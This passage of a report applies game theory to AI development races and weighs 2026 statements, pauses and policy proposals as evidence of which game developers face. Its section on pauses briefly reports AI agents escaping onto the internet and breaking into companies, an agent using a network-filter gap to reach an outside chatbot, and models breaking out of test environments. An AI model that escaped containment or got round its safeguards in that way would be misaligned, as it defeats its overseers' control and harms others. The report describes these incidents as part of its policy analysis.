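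### When developers disagree about the game

Developers who disagree about the risk may not agree on which game they are in. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Under the formula in Papenhausen's essay, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of losing control passes about 17 percent, if disaster is five times as bad as winning is good. If Amodei's figures are read as estimates of that chance, his range alone is wide enough to include both games.

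Game theorists usually assume that payoffs are common knowledge, meaning each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. If they aren't, a player has to plan for each type of rival it might face. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every possible type of player does the best it can, given its beliefs about the others' types.

Suppose each of two developers has either the leaders' payoffs or the investors' payoffs from the first table. Developers with the investors' payoffs always race. Those with the leaders' payoffs hold back only if the rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other has the leaders' payoffs, both race, even if both have them. Uncertainty about the rival's payoffs has removed mutual restraint as an equilibrium without changing anyone's preferences. Mutual restraint would be possible again if each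 thought the chance was 60 percent.

A developer may still race after learning its rival's true payoffs. If A discovers that B has the leaders' payoffs, but believes that B still sees only a 40 percent chance that A has them, A expects B to race and so races too. Evidence that privately convinces each developer of the danger may therefore not lead to restraint. Abraham and colleagues argue that coordination has to rest on common knowledge of the risks.

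When developers disagree about the risk, the more cautious one trusts its rival less but needs to trust it more in order to cooperate. Askell and colleagues point out that a less cautious company sees less to lose by breaking an agreement, so others trust it less. The cautious company also expects more harm if that rival gets ahead.

### When speed is safe or second place pays

In the earlier model, racing was worthwhile if the gain from speed, G = (0.5 − x)(A − B), was greater than the danger it added, which was c1 against a restrained rival and c2 − c1 against a racing one. Abraham and colleagues list several ways these quantities could differ from what they assume.

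| Possibility | Effect on the inequalities | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Second place is worth more (B > A) | G is negative, so racing never pays | Harmony |
| Racing makes a country less likely to come first (x > 0.5) | G is negative, so racing never pays | Harmony |
| Both of these | G is positive again | Depends on the danger, as before |
| Racing adds no danger (c1 = c2 = 0) | Racing pays if G > 0, and R = P | Racing is dominant, but nobody loses by it |
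| Racing makes disaster less likely (c1 and c2 are negative) | P is higher than R | Deadlock, if racing is still dominant |

Second place could be worth more than first if the second country could copy the technology cheaply and avoid the first one's mistakes. With A = 8, B = 10 and x = 0.25, G is −0.5. Under the payoffs Abraham and colleagues use, a higher prize for second place is enough for harmony, even if racing raises a country's chance of coming first. In their appendix, however, they say harmony requires that racing lower that chance, which they consider unrealistic.

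A large second-mover advantage would also undermine how this report sorts the games. All five games assume that a developer would rather its rival held back, but a developer that gains more by coming second than it loses from the danger its rival creates would want its rival to race.

Racing could make a country less likely to come first if racing caused minor accidents and the public reaction stalled development. This would have to happen often enough to cancel the usual benefits of speed. That seems unlikely unless the public blamed only the country that raced.

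Second place may also be worth more to one country than to the other. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be more focused on building the most advanced models and China on putting AI to wide use. If China can get most of AI's benefits by using it, no matter who builds it first, then China's G is small. China could then be in a stag hunt or harmony while the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma.

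Abraham and colleagues add that larger prizes may come with larger dangers. If G, c1 and c2 all doubled, the game would stay the same. So the claim that AGI will be more powerful than people expect isn't by itself a reason to choose one game over another.

### What a label can tell

Simple models are useful because they show where people disagree. Someone who says developers are in a prisoner's dilemma claims that G is greater than c1, and someone who says they are in a stag hunt denies it. The two can then argue about how much racing improves the odds of winning, or how dangerous a lone racer would be, instead of whether cooperation is naive.

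Roussel and colleagues warn that adding detail to a model may make it more opaque and applicable to fewer cases. Cobben and colleagues defend symmetric games, in which both players have the same payoffs, because these games separate the problem of whether to cooperate from differences in power or information. Requiring symmetry reduces the number of two-by-two games from 144 to 12.

Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral". It is neutral about the sizes of the prize and the danger, but it gives the danger a single value, which rules out chicken. The model therefore cannot help to settle a disagreement in which one side thinks AI development is a game of chicken.

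Naming the game is informative when the payoff comparisons it implies can be supported with evidence other than the behaviour the game is meant to explain or the policy it is meant to justify. Whoever names it also has to specify whose payoffs they mean, what counts as restraint, what other rivals are doing and the period over which payoffs are counted. The period matters in the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where a single round is a deadlock even when the whole race is a stag hunt.

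Developers may race in a stag hunt or a deadlock as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, so racing alone doesn't show which game they are in. A payoff table doesn't show it either if someone has filled it in to match their own view. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid this problem by presenting their first table only as the view they dispute.

Better evidence would come from a developer that kept racing after inspectors had confirmed that its rival was holding back. This would suggest that T is higher than R and count against a stag hunt. If the developer also supported an enforceable limit on both, that would count against deadlock. To tell a prisoner's dilemma from chicken, an observer would still have to find out whether the developer would hold back if its rival raced.

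## Which game frontier developers appear to face

Two questions identify which game AI developers face: would a developer hold back if it were sure its rivals would, and would it hold back if it were sure they would race? What developers said and did in 2026 partly answers these questions. Statements are the weakest evidence because developers give up almost nothing by making them. An action is stronger evidence if the developer gave up something valuable to take it.

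### What the companies said

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

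Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treated this as a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it fits a stag hunt equally well, because in both games a company that slows down alone does worse than one that keeps racing. It is evidence against chicken and harmony, in which a company would hold back even if its rivals raced. It is also evidence against deadlock, but only if the signatories' preferences match those of the people who run the companies.

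OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that "at some point" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. A company could say this even if it preferred mutual racing for now.

The September call for a slowdown was more definite. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed with him the same day. Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier calls. But a company would want a joint slowdown in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so this agreement doesn't show which of the two games the companies face.

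Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or deadlock. The observer thinks the company has a 90 percent chance of calling for a joint slowdown in either of the first two games, and a 45 percent chance in deadlock, where it might do so just to look responsible. If the company makes the call, the probability of deadlock falls from 33 to 20 percent. The other two games rise to 40 percent each, so the observer still has no reason to favour one over the other.

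The companies' requests are slightly more informative. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need an enforcer, while companies in a stag hunt may only need permission to talk and a way to check on each other. Amodei asked both for governments to help set the pace and for a waiver from American antitrust law so that companies could coordinate, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. At a staff meeting, Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause that would include rival laboratories, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. If he thought such a pause could last without penalties, he was treating the game as a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But companies in a stag hunt might also want a law, either to reassure each other or to bind developers outside the agreement.

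Amodei's clearest answer to the second identifying question concerns China. Berkowitz reports that Amodei wrote in the September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. So he would want American companies to race if China raced and the lead was running out. That fits a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt between the two countries and counts against chicken and harmony. He makes one exception in his November essay, where he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

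### What an estimate of the risk implies

Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity doesn't show which game he faces either. To know whether he would race against a restrained rival, we would need to know how dangerous he thinks AI would be if Anthropic built it without a close competitor. He thinks the risk isn't fixed and that developers can make it "very small" with the right choices.

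Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, have tried to supply the missing numbers. One imagines a company that believes AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if a competitor does. The commenter concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet for this company.

To extend this reasoning to a full game, suppose two companies each see the odds this way and care only about whether AI goes well. A company that races alone is sure to win, and if both race, each has an even chance. Racing alone is then worth 80, restraining alone 60, and mutual racing 70, the average of those two values. Which game the companies face depends on how safe they think a joint slowdown would be.

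| Chance of AI going well after a joint slowdown | Game |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | Stag hunt |
| 75 percent | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 65 percent | Deadlock |

Two companies that care only about safety can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma, if each thinks the world is safer with itself far ahead than with both moving slowly. Another commenter guesses that Amodei may put the risk below 1 percent if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first with him in charge. If so, racing alone would be worth more than 99, and a joint slowdown could hardly beat it. These are outsiders' guesses about what Amodei believes, but they illustrate why a high public estimate of the danger is poor evidence for a stag hunt when the person giving it trusts their own company much more than its rivals.

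### What the United States and China said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

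None of this would slow development. A rule about military decisions limits how states use AI, and they could follow it while racing to build better systems. The White House had also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is useful in all five games, even deadlock, because two states that both prefer to race still want to avoid an accidental war.

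The lack of a written text is a little more informative. Two states in a stag hunt benefit from writing a promise down, because each then knows exactly what the other expects. An unwritten promise lets each side remember the agreement differently, which suits a state that doesn't plan to keep it. But the talks may have been an early step, and diplomats often agree on principles before wording. The record between the two states is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, deadlock or a stag hunt with very little trust.

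### Whether the companies just want less competition

The companies could also favour a joint slowdown for commercial reasons. In September David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit.

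Leading companies could gain from a joint slowdown by spending less on computing power, competing less on price and keeping their lead over newcomers that cannot afford to comply with the rules. In the model used earlier, with m = 6, G = 2 and no danger, racing alone is worth 8, restraining alone 4, and mutual restraint and mutual racing 6 each. If a joint slowdown saves each company 1, the payoff for mutual restraint rises to 7. The order is now T > R > P > S, so the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma even though there is no danger. Members of a cartel face the same problem when they agree to limit production and each is tempted to produce more.

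The capture reading is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, but it gives a different reason for the dilemma and a different reason to worry about an enforcer. A government that enforces the companies' agreement protects the public if the companies mainly fear disaster, but if they mainly want higher profits, the government would be enforcing a cartel, and customers would pay more or wait longer for better products.

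Sacks's dare is a poor test of which reading is right, because a company that sincerely feared disaster might also refuse to slow down alone. It would be better to look at these kinds of evidence:

- **The rules a company supports.** One seeking capture should want rules that are expensive for newcomers and that shield it from lawsuits and stricter laws. Amodei opposes weakening AI companies' liability and thinks American states should mostly be free to go further than a federal law, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This counts somewhat against capture.
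- **When it calls for restraint.** The leader gains most from a slowdown that freezes everyone's position. If a company calls for one when it is ahead and goes quiet when it falls behind, it probably wants to protect its lead. Musk's support is interesting here because his company was not among the leaders, though a laggard might welcome limits that mostly affect the companies ahead of it.
- **What it gives up.** Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That could be an expensive decision, if safety was the real reason for it.
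- **How investors react.** If investors had expected higher profits from a joint slowdown, AI stocks should have risen after the September call, but they fell. This is only weak evidence against capture, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded, and companies that sell chips to them would lose from a slowdown even if the two of them gained.

Berkowitz suggests another motive: the companies may have had no other way to avoid a crackdown on terms they didn't choose. At the time, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. A company in deadlock might support moderate limits to head off a ban. If that was the motive, support should fade once a ban looks unlikely.

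### Promises with deadlines, and continued spending

On 29 September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

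If the companies meet these deadlines, that will be little evidence of which game they are in, because a company can hire auditors and still develop AI as fast as possible. Even a company in deadlock could sign. If some of them miss the deadlines, that would suggest that companies don't keep voluntary promises even when doing so requires little of them. The auditors may be more useful later, if they can confirm to other companies that a rival has stopped.

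Meanwhile, the biggest technology companies keep spending on computing power. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, mostly for AI, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of US GDP in 2027.

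This spending shows that the companies aren't preparing for a long halt, but it doesn't show why. In a stag hunt, a company that expects its rivals to race would spend just as much as one in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. A company could also limit its training of new models and still need more computers to serve its customers. It would be more revealing if a company kept increasing its training budget after its rivals had verifiably cut theirs.

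### Pauses and delays

OpenAI slowed or paused its work several times in 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into at least two other companies, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its new model, Astra. Its safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. It had launched the model by 11 September. In mid-August it also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

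The longest full pause began on 20 September, after an agent in training found and used a gap in a network filter to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned that agent's training run and planned to start a new one with more safety measures, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and the company's other public services ran as normal. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

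OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It did not ask its rivals to stop too. For a pause of this length, it seems to have been playing harmony, because it held back without any assurance that others would. It might not do the same for six months. In the first days of a pause, a company can fix a known fault, which may remove a lot of danger with little delay. Each further week adds delay but probably removes less danger, so a company that is in harmony over a two-week pause can be in a prisoner's dilemma over a long one.

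OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing than it appears. Siddiqui reports that the company was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training might have freed some computers for paying customers.

We can't tell from these events whether a rival would match a pause. Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, but it did so because its own models had broken out of test environments. Both companies slowed down for a while because of their own incidents, and a company in any of the five games might do that if carrying on was dangerous enough.

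Anthropic's six-week training delay is better evidence because no incident prompted it. The company put off pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day that proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But this was another statement, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would slow down in response.

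How much we can infer from the delay depends on how far it sets Anthropic back. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so by that measure Anthropic is taking a serious risk. But Lifland estimates the real delay at two or three days, about 3 percent of the same lead, which would mean Anthropic is giving up very little.

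Anthropic may be giving up nothing by delaying. One LessWrong commenter asks whether it had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody at the company would expose it. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could help settle this by checking what it had planned before the delay and what it used its computers for instead.

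Some safety practices may benefit the company that adopts them. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If safety attracts good staff, a company may adopt it for that reason alone. This would be a harmony game, and we could not infer from it whether the company would slow down. Mowshowitz is more critical, arguing that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety and that this encourages other companies to race too.

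The leading American companies probably prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, which counts against deadlock. They probably also wouldn't hold back for long while close rivals raced, which counts against chicken and harmony for anything more than a short pause. That leaves a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The evidence doesn't strongly favour either, because no company has yet had to choose what to do after its main rivals had verifiably stopped.

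### When each side misreads the other

The psychologist Scott Plous faced a similar problem when he studied the nuclear arms race. Both superpowers were building weapons, which was consistent with several games, so he looked for evidence of what their leaders wanted. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) compared survey data from the US Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite with public declarations by both sides. Plous later asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of American and Soviet leaders.

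Plous concluded that the superpowers were in what he called a perceptual dilemma. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) defines it by three conditions: both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to every other outcome, both want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, and each believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed.

Both sides have the payoffs of a stag hunt, in which R is highest and S lowest. But each thinks the other has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, in which T is highest. If that makes them trust each other too little to hold back, both race, and each takes the other's racing as confirmation of what it already believed.

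Plous accepted that American and Soviet preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but he thought the perceptual dilemma was a better description by the time he wrote. AI companies could change in the same way. If their leaders became much more worried about disaster during 2026, the companies may have moved from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt while still expecting their rivals to behave as before.

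His suggested remedy was a clear series of disarmament steps, each with a time limit. The time limits reduce the harm from misjudging the other side, and the series gives that side more than one chance to notice and respond. Irving's proposal for a conditional pause follows much the same principle.

Surveys like these may mislead. Politicians have an obvious motive to say they prefer peace. People standing in for Soviet leaders may not have known what those leaders wanted, and the Australian and Israeli answers show only how outsiders saw the two superpowers.

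In a comparable survey for AI, the heads of leading companies would rank the four outcomes for a specific form of restraint, such as a six-month halt in training more capable models. They would then guess how each of their rivals would rank them. The answers would have to be confidential, because a public answer is also a message to rivals and regulators. If most of them put mutual restraint first but expected their rivals to put racing alone first, they would be in a perceptual dilemma. The surveys of AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues use don't provide these rankings, because they measure how likely people think disaster is.

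Public statements give some hints about how the two countries see each other. Berkowitz writes that nobody in China was having a similar moment of alarm in September, and that Sacks and others warned of adversaries with no such qualms about safety. China's call in November for human control of AI might mean that these Americans have misjudged it, but a government that intended to race would have reason to say the same thing, so the call alone can't show whether they have.

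The table below lists observations about a developer that would be more informative than the record so far. "Verified" means confirmed by inspectors whom all sides trust.

| Observation | Favours | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps racing after a verified stop by all its main rivals | Prisoner's dilemma, chicken or deadlock | Stag hunt, harmony |
| It stops soon after a verified stop by its rivals, although it would face no penalty for racing | Stag hunt or harmony | Chicken, deadlock, and a prisoner's dilemma unless it fears that rivals will resume |
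| It stays stopped for months although it knows a close rival is racing | Chicken or harmony | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, deadlock |
| It races against rivals that have stopped, but supports an enforceable limit on everyone | Prisoner's dilemma or chicken | Stag hunt, harmony, deadlock |
| It privately opposes a limit on speed even if the limit would bind every rival | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, harmony |
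| It tries to commit itself irreversibly to racing, but slows down if a rival does so first | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, harmony, deadlock |
| Its leaders confidentially rank mutual restraint first, but expect rivals to rank racing alone first | Stag hunt with misperception (a perceptual dilemma) | Prisoner's dilemma, chicken, deadlock |
| It supports limits only while it is ahead, or only if newcomers bear most of the cost | Regulatory capture | Concern about risk as the main motive |

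## Measures that change the game

On the evidence from 2026, the leading American companies are probably in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so it is useful to know which measures would work in both. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make developers more willing to cooperate. One is trust that the other side will cooperate, and the other four each correspond to one of the four payoffs.

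| Factor | What changes | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival seems likelier to restrain | No effect in a single round | Helps | Makes racing more tempting |
| Shared upside | R rises | Can make restraint self-enforcing | Helps | Can make restraint self-enforcing |
| Low exposure | S rises | Can turn the game into chicken | Helps | Makes it easier to yield |
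| Low advantage | T falls | Can make restraint self-enforcing | Helps | Can make restraint self-enforcing |
| Shared downside | P falls | Can turn the game into chicken | Helps | Makes each side more careful |

If its rival is holding back, a developer chooses between the payoff for mutual restraint (R) and the payoff for racing alone (T). A measure that changes only the payoff for restraining alone (S) or for mutual racing (P) therefore cannot make mutual restraint self-enforcing. If a government guarantee raised S from 3 to 5 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer would hold back against a racing rival, since 5 is more than the 4.5 it would get by racing too. But it would still race against a restrained rival, since racing alone gives 7 and mutual restraint gives 6.

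Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true. A government that can't tell which game it faces can therefore plan for the prisoner's dilemma, at the risk of paying for more enforcement than it needs.

### Fines, liability and licences

In the prisoner's dilemma with G = 2, c1 = 1 and c2 = 1.5, a fine f on racing creates a stag hunt if it is between 1 and 1.5, and makes restraint dominant if it is more than 1.5. In the stag hunt, a larger fine reduces how much each side must trust the other to show restraint.

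| Fine | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | – |
| 1.1 | 5.9 | 6 | 3.4 | 3 | Stag hunt | 80 percent |
| 1.4 | 5.6 | 6 | 3.1 | 3 | Stag hunt | 20 percent |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 | Harmony | – |

For a fine f between 1 and 1.5, the trust threshold is 3 − 2f. A fine just above 1 leaves the threshold close to 1, so it achieves little unless the developers can also check on each other. If the government detects racing only half the time, the boundaries double to 2 and 3. At a 10 percent detection rate they are 10 and 15, which may be more than a company can pay.

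Liability works like a fine that a developer pays only if it causes harm. It deters less when both developers race, because they split the damages. In this example, two racers cause 1.5 times as much expected harm as one, so each would expect to pay three quarters of what a lone racer would. Restraint would then be dominant only if a lone racer's expected damages were above 2, rather than 1.5. Liability also can't deter a developer from risking a disaster that would leave nobody to sue.

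A regulator that licenses training runs can forbid dangerous ones instead of charging for them. This avoids the problem of companies that can't pay, but the regulator has to judge in advance which runs are dangerous, and a developer may be able to move abroad or train in secret.

Companies can also set up their own enforcer. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants for the industry, and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. The nuclear institute has a better reputation, likely in part because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. If AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, an industry body without such backing would probably have the same trouble as Responsible Care.

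### Sharing the prize

A government or a contract could instead make winning less valuable. In the model behind these payoffs, first place is worth 10 and second place 2. If the winner had to give 2 to the loser, the prizes would be 8 and 4, and G would fall from 2 to 1. A transfer of more than 2 makes the game a stag hunt, and one of more than 3 makes restraint dominant. Mutual restraint is still worth 6, because each developer is as likely to receive the transfer as to pay it. Unlike a fine for racing, the transfer doesn't require anyone to find out who raced.

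Sharing the gains requires the winner to pay, and a developer with a decisive lead might refuse. It also has little effect on a government that wants to dominate its rivals, since dominance can't be divided. In 2018, OpenAI made a different kind of promise, that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. That would lower the leader's exposure, but only if OpenAI agreed that the leader fit that description.

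*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary paper, proposes that the leader offer knowledge instead of money in exchange for restraint. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear states share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build them, but only nine have. Alliances also contributed to this restraint, and some critics think the civilian help has spread weapons technology.

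In one model, a leader and a laggard both do research, and some discoveries harm both when first deployed. Whoever reaches "transformative" AI first gets a large benefit, and the other is made worse off. The laggard can agree to give up one kind of research in exchange for some of the leader's other discoveries.

Cash can't secure the laggard's restraint. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer threaten to race. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep it. The two sides also save money by not making the same discoveries twice, and the laggard avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

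Whether the leader and a laggard in AI development can reach a deal depends on how far apart they are. When near-term AI advances bring only small benefits, the leader can keep a laggard out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When those benefits and the prize for being first are both large, the laggard has to be close enough to make the leader bargain. Under some conditions, the gap must fall within a middle range. Stafford and Trager find that a deal can survive imperfect monitoring, partly because a leader that hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it.

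Such a deal is closer to settling a game of chicken than to mutual restraint, because the laggard gives up the dangerous research while the leader continues it. The deal also needs a clear line between what the leader shares and what the laggard gives up. That line is easier to draw between a nuclear reactor and a bomb than in AI, where the same model may be able to help with both medical research and building its own successor.

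### Inspectors, conditional pacts and shared evidence

Inspectors may be enough for mutual restraint in a stag hunt, but a single-round prisoner's dilemma also requires enforcement. In chicken, inspectors can do harm, because a developer that learns its rival has stopped knows it can safely race.

A pact can protect its first members by binding nobody until enough others have joined. Suppose two developers will both race unless they have a pact, and the pact takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs gets R, the payoff for mutual restraint, if the other also signs, and P, the payoff for mutual racing, if the other doesn't. A developer that refuses gets P either way. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, because the condition removes the risk of restraining alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, each developer would still gain by cheating once the pact is in force, so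 the pact also needs a penalty.

A larger group of developers has to choose how many must sign a pact before it takes effect. If some can stay out, each may hope to be one of them, as in chicken. If every developer must sign, any one of them can block the pact, including one that prefers to race.

Evidence of danger can change the game without a pact if it raises developers' estimates of c1 and becomes common knowledge. Askell and colleagues think this may matter most between countries with different languages and cultures. Evidence that raises only their estimates of c2 can turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken instead.

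### When punishing speed does harm

*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, examines when regulation helps. Its evolutionary model uses the same type of race as the experiment described earlier, but the developers in it copy whichever strategy has been earning more instead of reasoning about their rivals.

Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and the prize is much larger than anything developers earn along the way. If p is the chance that an unsafe winner suffers a setback and loses everything, the payoffs per unit of time are proportional to 1.5(1 − p) for racing alone, 0.5 for mutual restraint, 0.75(1 − p) for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. The table shows which game these payoffs produce for different values of p.

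| Chance of a setback | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33 percent | Deadlock | Unsafe development, which leaves developers better off |
| 33 to 67 percent | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe development, which leaves them worse off |
| 67 to 78 percent | Stag hunt in which racing is risk-dominant | Unsafe development, which leaves them worse off |
| Above 78 percent | Stag hunt in which restraint is risk-dominant | Safe development |

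Punishing speed helps in the two middle rows but does harm in the first. At a 20 percent risk, for example, two unsafe developers get 0.6 each and two safe ones get 0.5, so a punishment that made both develop safely would reduce their earnings by a sixth.

Han and colleagues compared punishments with rewards in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021) and found that punishment could suppress useful innovation when risk was low. Rewarding safe developers avoided this in several scenarios. In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), developers could choose whether to pledge to be safe, and only those that broke a pledge were punished. This worked at every level of risk in a short race, because developers with good reason to move fast could decline to pledge. *Artificial Intelligence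 Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2022), by Cimpeanu and colleagues, added networks in which some developers have far more influence than others. It suggested that regulators might change a whole industry's behaviour by targeting a few developers.

These results don't transfer easily to catastrophic risk. Stafford and Trager object that Han's 2020 model relies on a process like natural selection to eliminate unsafe developers, whereas in their model one developer's failure also harms the others. If the public also bears the harm, a fine can be worthwhile even if it leaves developers poorer. The race experiment is another reason for caution, because people responded to risk much less than an evolutionary simulation predicted.

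### Amodei's legislation

Amodei published five principles for AI legislation on 30 November 2026: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a rule for pacing the frontier. The first three mainly make racing easier to detect. For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would lower G, because a developer that gets ahead would have less chance to turn a small lead into a large one. He also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model's training or release, which works like a licence.

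In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued, and that liability alone isn't enough either.

This programme suits a prisoner's dilemma between companies, since a law binds them whether or not they trust each other. His "race to the top" relies on a game closer to harmony. He seems to assume that China will race if it can. He wants talks with China, but also export controls to preserve the American lead.

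It is uncertain whether such a law will pass. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. The White House might still oppose it.

### Plan A and its order of steps

The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" proposes an international effort to control when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Under the plan, countries reach an agreement before the United States seriously regulates its own companies, although the group's "How to pace the US frontier" accepts that starting with domestic regulation may be good. Domestic rules are easier to enforce, but American companies will resist them more if they expect Chinese companies to race.

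Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks they would gain too little time. He estimates that a 60 to 90 day waiting period, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He also thinks Amodei relies too much on a domestic slowdown. He would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research instead of judging whether each model's safety has kept up with its abilities. A cap is probably easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can judge a safety argument.

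Lifland wants the United States to pause before any deal. This makes sense if China is in a stag hunt, or in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which it expects the United States to resume. If China races anyway, he would move to "Plan B", which adds efforts to slow China down, so he doesn't have to know in advance which game China is playing. If he is wrong about the game, the United States mainly loses whatever lead it gives up before it finds out.

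### Carlsmith on building the brakes

Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that humanity should at least "build the brakes", so that it can slow down if stronger evidence shows that it has to. He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. He doesn't assume that AI development must be a prisoner's dilemma. However, he expects any agreement to involve states that don't trust each other not to race where inspectors can't see, so verification is central to his argument.

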